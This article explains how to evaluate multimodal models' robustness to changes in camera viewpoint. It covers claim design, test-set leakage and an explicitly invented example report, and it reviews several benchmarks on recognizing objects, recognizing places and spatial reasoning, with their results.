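Some models can run code on a picture before they answer. A model that fails to recognize an upside-down bus may rotate the image by 180 degrees and then identify the bus correctly. The system has solved the task, but its perception still depends on orientation.

How much image tools help depends on how the viewpoint changed. Rotating the image undoes a camera roll completely, and cropping partly makes up for distance. Neither can turn an overhead view into a side view, because the side of the object isn't in the picture. If the test objects are online, a model with web search may find the same picture with the object's name beside it, so search should be off unless the objects are private.

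The evaluator should run the test both with and without tools. Someone deciding whether to use the product needs the score with tools, since that is the system they will get, along with the extra time and cost per picture. A researcher asking whether the model recognizes objects from any angle needs the score without tools. If only the score with tools is available, perhaps because the developer doesn't let customers turn them off, the report can describe the deployed system but not the model's perception.

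### Three claims

The weakest useful claim is that a model is accurate under certain conditions, for example that it correctly names 86% of household objects viewed from 70 degrees above. Supporting this claim requires a sample of objects and views that resembles the intended use, correct labels, an uncertainty interval, and the controls for whether the model can answer without using the image. It doesn't require ordinary pictures for comparison or any knowledge of the training data.

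A stronger claim is that viewpoint has little effect on the model. Testing this requires matched pairs and a limit, set in advance, on what counts as "little", such as less than 5 points. The whole confidence interval for the accuracy gap must lie within that limit. A gap of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8 isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the claim, because it is compatible with a loss of 8 points. Narrow intervals require many objects. If the gap varies between objects with a standard deviation of 25 points, a 95% interval of 2 points either side requires about 600 objects. The model must also be accurate on ordinary views.

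The strongest claim is that the model generalizes to viewpoints that were not in its training data. Even perfect accuracy can't establish this without evidence that those viewpoints were absent, and for a closed model only the developer could supply that evidence.

### Private test sets and their replacement

Asadi and colleagues call for private or regularly updated benchmarks because developers' web crawls eventually include public ones. But outsiders can't check the labels in a private benchmark. Piercy and colleagues were able to correct 20.5% of the answers in LVBench, a widely used video benchmark, because it was public.

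A private test set also becomes less private each time someone uses it. To test a model that runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the pictures there. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the pictures or training on them, but the evaluator usually can't verify that the developer complies.

It helps to build replacement test sets at the start. An evaluator could scan 900 objects, split them at random into three batches of 300, and use one batch at a time. Random splitting makes the batches equally hard on average, whereas a new set collected later may differ in difficulty, as ImageNet-V2 did. After retiring a batch, the evaluator can publish it so that others can check the labels and scoring.

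Running a new model on both an old batch and an unused one may reveal a leak. A much higher score on the old batch suggests that its pictures reached the training data. But if accuracy varies between objects with a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two batches of 300 has a standard error of about 2 points, so a leak that raised the score by 2 or 3 points would probably go unnoticed.

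### An invented report

The model, the test and all the numbers in this example are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, fixed before the run | Raising the camera from 20 to 70 degrees lowers accuracy by less than 5 points |
| Model | Model M, version of August 3, tested through the developer's servers on September 10 and 11 |
| Objects | 300 household objects in 60 equal categories, scanned by the authors and unpublished; first of three batches |
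| Pictures | Four matched pairs per object (two sides, two backgrounds), 2,400 pictures in all, each 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with the object filling the same share of both pictures in a pair |
| Prompt | The same for every picture: name the main object, or say that the picture doesn't show enough |
| Settings | Medium reasoning limit, three runs, random order, tools on and off, no web search |
| Scoring | A list of accepted names; two people who don't know the viewpoint mark all other answers |
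| People | 40 people with no time limit, each naming every object once, which gives five answers per picture |

| | Correct at 20 degrees (%) | Correct at 70 degrees (%) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M, tools off | 94.1 | 86.3 | 7.8 (5.2 to 10.4) |
| Model M, tools on | 94.6 | 88.9 | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.1) |
| People | 98.1 | 96.0 | 2.1 (1.0 to 3.2) |

With tools off, Model M declined to answer on 0.5% of the pictures at 20 degrees and 4.0% at 70 degrees. These count as incorrect because people could name nearly all the objects from both heights. The reasoning limit cut off no answers. Two other prompts gave gaps of 7.1 and 8.6 points. Of the 300 replies to requests without a picture, 291 requested a picture and 9 named an object. Resending 200 pictures on the last day gave no sign of an update. A search of a public web collection found overhead photographs for 52 of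 the 60 categories.

The claim fails with tools off because the whole interval lies above 5 points. With tools on, the interval includes 5, so the result is inconclusive.

A paper on the test may state, "With tools off, Model M correctly named the main object in 86.3% of our pictures taken from 70 degrees above the horizontal, 7.8 percentage points less than in those taken from 20 degrees."

The test can't show that model M generalizes to viewpoints it never saw in training. Overhead photographs of most of these categories are on the public web, and the developer may have collected, licensed or rendered some for the other eight.

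## How frontier multimodal models perform when the viewpoint changes

Suppose a rooftop camera photographs a bus waiting at a junction. An evaluator could ask a model to name the vehicle, to pick out the same junction from four street-level photographs, or to say whether someone across the road would see the bus to the left or right of the traffic light. All three tasks involve a change of viewpoint, but a model can do one and fail another.

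Many recent papers on viewpoint test the second and third abilities. The dramatic failures they report are not evidence that frontier models can't recognize objects from unusual angles.

### Naming the object

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can name an object when software changes its position, size, orientation or background. Each object in its benchmark, V2R-Bench, comes from one of 90 categories, so guessing would score about 1%. GPT-4o correctly named 27 to 32% of the objects, depending on which factor changed, and did best of the 21 models on three of the four factors. When the position changed, 17 of the other 20 models scored below 10%.

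These models are old now, and their scores are hard to interpret. Each score pools all the settings of a factor, so it can't be compared with a separate score for a large, upright, centered object. Fan and colleagues looked more closely at LLaVA, an open model, and found that accuracy rose sharply with object size until the object filled about 1% of the picture, then levelled off. Small objects may therefore explain much of the failure.

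For 15 of the 21 models, the published accuracy under changed orientation equals the accuracy under changed background to a tenth of a point. Separate measurements would hardly ever match this often, so we can't use these results to determine which factor matters more. The orientation test also just rotates the object within the picture, as if the camera had been rolled, so it never shows a new side of the object.

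GPT-4o's robustness scores for naming objects were between 98 and 100 out of 100, despite its low accuracy. One component of that score is

$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_v (M_v - \bar M)^2}$$

where $M_v$ is the accuracy under variation v and $\bar M$ is the average over all N variations. This rewards steady accuracy, however low. One version of LLaVA-1.6 named 1.9% of objects under changed orientation and had a robustness score of 100. C also can't fall below 0.5, even for a model that is always right in half of the orientations and always wrong in the others.

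Some of the failures seem to arise after the model has processed the picture. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features inside Qwen2-VL, and it identified 65.9% of the objects, while the model itself named at most 17.5% under any factor. The classifier had the advantage of training on the task, but the features evidently contained more information about the objects than the model's answers did.

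V2R-Bench is weak evidence about how well models name objects seen from unusual viewpoints. Ollikka and Abbas's test of unusual poses is more relevant, although it offered only two names to choose from for each picture. Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people on that test. OODBench tests whether models can tell if an object is present, but it doesn't vary the viewpoint.

*SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tests a related ability, matching an object across views. A model sees three or four photographs of cars from different angles and has to find the one that shows a different car. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored at least 0.90 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.98 or 0.99. Paint color alone may be enough to answer some of the questions. The camera also only moved around the cars horizontally, so the results don't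 show whether the models would recognize a car from below.

### Recognizing a place from another side

Clinicians measure the second ability with the Four Mountains Test. A patient studies a picture of a landscape, then looks for the same landscape among four pictures from another direction. Scores fall with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. Frey (2026), in *4MT-VLM*, adapted the test for VLMs:

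1. Frey rendered 100 computer-generated landscapes, each with four landmarks. Some versions have colored objects as landmarks and others only bare peaks.
2. Each question has a study picture and four options. One option shows the studied place, and the others show different places with the same kinds of landmark in other arrangements.
3. All four options show their scenes from the same direction, which is 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees away from that of the study picture. The lighting and weather also change, even at 0 degrees, so a model can't simply match identical images.
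4. One person and 16 models answered the same 100 questions, 20 at each angle.

A model could name every landmark correctly from every side and still have to guess, because the answer options differ in how the landmarks are arranged.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna is one of three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI, and Qwen3-VL-235B is a large open-weight model.

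| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | All rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 75 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 45 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 19 |

Luna recognized every place from the original direction but got only 25 of the 80 rotated questions right. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 22% to 42%, so Luna may have done no better than guessing. Gemini did somewhat better on the rotated questions but got a third of the unrotated ones wrong. Frey recommends judging robustness to viewpoint relative to the unrotated score, since a model that can't identify a place from the original direction has a score that can't fall much when the camera moves.

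At 135 degrees, the 16 models together got 15% right, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so something was probably drawing them towards wrong answers. Frey suggests that they may match an option to a mirror image of the study picture, which would work better at 180 degrees than at 135. The published p-value of 0.000009 overstates the evidence, because the 320 answers come from the same 20 questions. A few questions with a particularly tempting wrong option could account for much of the effect.

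The human result shows that the questions can be solved, but one person's score can't establish what people normally score. The person and the models also received different instructions. The person was told that the wrong options showed the same landmarks in a different arrangement, photographed from the same direction as the right one. The models' instructions referred to "four mountain peaks", even when the landmarks were colored objects, and called for a comparison in two to four sentences. Better instructions might close some of the gap, although none of the six versions Frey tried on Qwen2.5-VL-32B raised its rotated score above chance.

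### Moving the wrong options further away

Frey also tested whether the models failed because the places were too similar. The distance between two layouts i and j, each with K landmarks, is

$$D(i,j) = \min_\phi \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert R(\phi)\,p_{ik} - p_{jk} \rVert$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the position of landmark k in layout i and R(φ) rotates the layout by the angle φ. The formula finds the rotation that makes the two layouts match best, then averages the remaining distances between corresponding landmarks. If two layouts of four landmarks differ only in one landmark that is 20 meters out of place, D is at most 5 meters.

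In the main test, the closest wrong option was typically 6.8 meters from the right one by this measure. Frey then replaced the wrong options with places typically at least 31.4 meters away, but kept the study pictures, the right answers and the camera angles. Gemini's score on rotated questions rose from 39% to 85%, and Luna's from 31% to 55%.

To reach 85%, Gemini must have understood the task and extracted some information about the layout that remained useful after the camera moved. Frey concludes that frontier models have a mental map of the scene, but one too coarse to distinguish similar places.

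That may be right, but a model might also answer correctly without a map. It could notice that two landmarks are close together and the other two are far apart, which is true from any direction. That would let it reject very different places but not similar ones. The new wrong options may also look different enough from the right one to give away the answer without the study picture. An evaluator could check this by asking the same questions without that picture.

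Frey's conclusion also doesn't extend to the open models. Increasing the distance changed the rotated scores of five of them by between −6 and +10 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. There is little evidence that these models have any usable map.

The models' errors also don't show whether the models were guessing. Someone with a rough sense of the layout should most often choose the wrong option closest to the right one, as the person did in 10 of 14 errors. The models chose the closest, middle and farthest wrong options in 30, 37 and 33% of their errors. Guessing would produce this nearly even split, but so would a map too coarse to distinguish any of the four options in the main test.

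Luna's score of 31% therefore depends heavily on which wrong options the test included. A report that gives only the camera angle and the score omits these options, which were a major source of the test's difficulty.

### Working out how a view would change

The third ability is reasoning about the change itself. *Rotated, but How Far?* tests this with pairs of product photographs from a turntable. Nine open models detected whether the object had turned in 84.2% of cases on average. They did much worse at judging the size of the turn:

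| | Did it turn? (%) | Less than, exactly or more than 90°? (%) | Small, medium or large turn? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models, average | 84.2 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 40.3 | 53.1 |
| People | 100.0 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Guessing | – | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The first task may be easier than it sounds. The collection has one photograph of each product per angle, so a pair without a turn is presumably the same photograph twice. If so, a model can detect a turn just by checking whether the two photographs differ.

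When asked to choose the exact angle, three open models picked 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, although the nine possible angles included 30, 45 and 135. They did the same when the researchers removed the pictures, so the preference comes largely from the text. People got only 56.5% of the exact angles right, but their errors were usually small, such as confusing 30 degrees with 45.

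The models' internal features contained more information about the rotation than their answers reflected. A simple classifier trained on those features sorted rotations into small, medium and large more accurately than the models did, though it had the advantage of training on labeled examples. Stronger evidence comes from a method that decodes a rough estimate of the rotation from a model's features and gives it back to the model as text. This raised average accuracy across eight rotation tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points in three models.

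Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this third ability is separate from recognition. Besides matching cars, the models they tested had to choose the picture showing an object after a described turn, such as 135 degrees clockwise. Scores again range from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

| | Finding the different car among four | Turning a car mentally | Turning a household product mentally |
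|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.98 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

GPT-4.1 matched cars across views perfectly but couldn't predict how a car would look after a turn. An evaluator who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that GPT-4.1 doesn't recognize cars from different sides. The spacing of the scores on the turning task is consistent with a set of only 20 questions, in which case GPT-5 answered 17 correctly and GPT-4.1 answered two. Even with so few questions, the gap between GPT-4.1's scores on the two tasks is far too large to be chance.

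Some models did poorly on questions about side views even when they were told the starting arrangement in words. For example, if a can is nearer to the camera than a box, someone who walks around to the left side of the table will see the box on the left. GPT-5 scored 0.53 on these questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.38, while people scored 0.89. Neither model had to find the objects or judge their positions, so poor recognition can't explain these errors.

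Question wording can also change which model looks better. In one task, a person's head turns, and the model must give the direction from either the viewer's perspective or the person's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.94 on the viewer's version and −0.66 on the person's, where it got about 17% of the two-option questions right. It apparently answered from the viewer's perspective both times, which Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues call an egocentric bias. But people scored only 0.25 on the viewer's version, so they may have had trouble with the wording too.

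Low resolution probably does not explain the poor results. The main test reduced images to at most 256 pixels, but a group of open models did not systematically improve when given the originals, which had nearly ten times as many pixels.

### The same scene from eight directions

*Diagnosing Spatial Consistency across Perspectives and Viewpoints in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes viewed from eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Some questions concern the camera's perspective, such as where the bench is relative to the trash can, and the right answer changes as the camera moves. Others concern an object's perspective, such as where the road is for somebody sitting on the bench, and have the same answer from all eight directions.

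| | Camera's perspective (%) | Object's perspective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.9 | 22.4 |
| People | 97.7 | 83.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Gemini must have found the named objects in most of the pictures to do so well from the camera's perspective, so its failure from the object's perspective is unlikely to come mainly from poor recognition. The failure could still be partly visual, because the model has to see which way the bench or the dog faces before it can reason about left and right.

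Kim and colleagues also measured how often a model's eight answers about a scene were consistent with one another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this consistency was 39.3 points lower than accuracy. They interpret such gaps as a possible sign of shortcut reasoning, but at 89% accuracy, independent mistakes alone would produce a gap of about 50 points over eight views.

Some scores near chance may come from a model giving the same answer regardless of the question. All three Gemma 3 models scored exactly 25.00% on questions asked from the camera's perspective, the same as always choosing the most frequent answer. An evaluator should read the answers before concluding that such a model cannot reason about space.

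### Progress across Claude generations

In *MultiView-Bench*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can combine several views into one description. Each scene contains two objects and three colored axes. For each axis, the model has to say whether one object lies in the positive direction from the other, in the negative direction, or level with it. There are 27 possible answers, so guessing scores 3.7%.

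The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns come from a simpler version with three flat views, with the axes in their usual directions in the first of these columns and rotated by 180 degrees in the second.

| | One view | Six views | Flat views, usual axes | Flat views, turned axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
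| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 55.7 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 63.3 | 83.7 | 82.3 |

Newer models did much better with six views than with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from the extra views. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best six-view score of the 15 models tested, seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. Each version of the test has only 100 scenes, so that lead could be due to chance, but the improvement since Sonnet 4 is too large for chance to explain.

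Better vision may not account for all of that improvement. The two oldest Claude models answered without extended reasoning, while the three newer ones could reason before answering. Testing the newer models with reasoning switched off would show how much the reasoning contributed.

The results with turned axes help explain the early failures. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 got every question wrong, which is worse than guessing. They had apparently ignored the drawn axes and assumed the usual directions. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 largely overcame this at 180 degrees, but oblique angles still caused trouble, and Opus 4.8 fell to 64.0% when the axes were turned by 23 degrees.

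The results differed on a supposedly easier version, in which the second object always lay on one of the axes. Sonnet 3.7 scored 42.0% in its single run, and Opus 4.8 averaged 40.3%. Because the objects were always level along two of the three axes, a model that readily answered "level" had an advantage. Newer models may have lost points by treating small apparent offsets as real.

### What these results let an evaluator claim

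These results bear on only two of the three claims in the previous section, accuracy under stated conditions and whether viewpoint has little effect. They can't support the third, that models generalize to new viewpoints, because none of the studies showed that the changed condition was new to the models.

| Test | What changed | Why the condition may be familiar | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
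| Fan and colleagues | Position, size, rotation within the picture, background | Such changes are common in photographs | How accurately older models name objects under these changes |
| Frey | Camera direction around a landscape | Training data may include similar renderings | Accuracy at recognizing places, and evidence against "little effect" |
| *Rotated, but How Far?* | Turn of an object about its vertical axis | The photographs come from a public collection | Accuracy at detecting and judging turns |
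| Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues | Horizontal viewpoint, object's turn | Several of the image sources are public | Accuracy at matching and at spatial reasoning, separately |
| Kim and colleagues | Camera direction, in eight steps | Many scenes come from public datasets | Accuracy from the camera's and the object's perspective |
| Zhang, Sui and colleagues | Number of views, direction of the axes | The scenes imitate common 3D software | Accuracy at combining views, and evidence that axis direction matters |

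Luna's fall from 100% to 31% is strong evidence against the claim that viewpoint has little effect on recognizing similar places, but not against the same claim about naming objects. It also doesn't show that the rotated views were unfamiliar. *Rotated, but How Far?* uses a turntable collection with 72 views of each product, and a model could have trained on those photographs without learning to judge the angle between them.

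An evaluator can separate recognition from spatial reasoning by adding a naming question to each spatial test. Before asking how far a teapot has turned between two pictures, the evaluator shows the model each picture alone in a fresh conversation and asks what the object is. If the model names the teapot in both pictures but misjudges the turn, the error is in spatial reasoning. If it calls the teapot a helmet in one picture, the viewpoint has affected recognition, and the spatial question can't show how well the model reasons about objects it recognizes.
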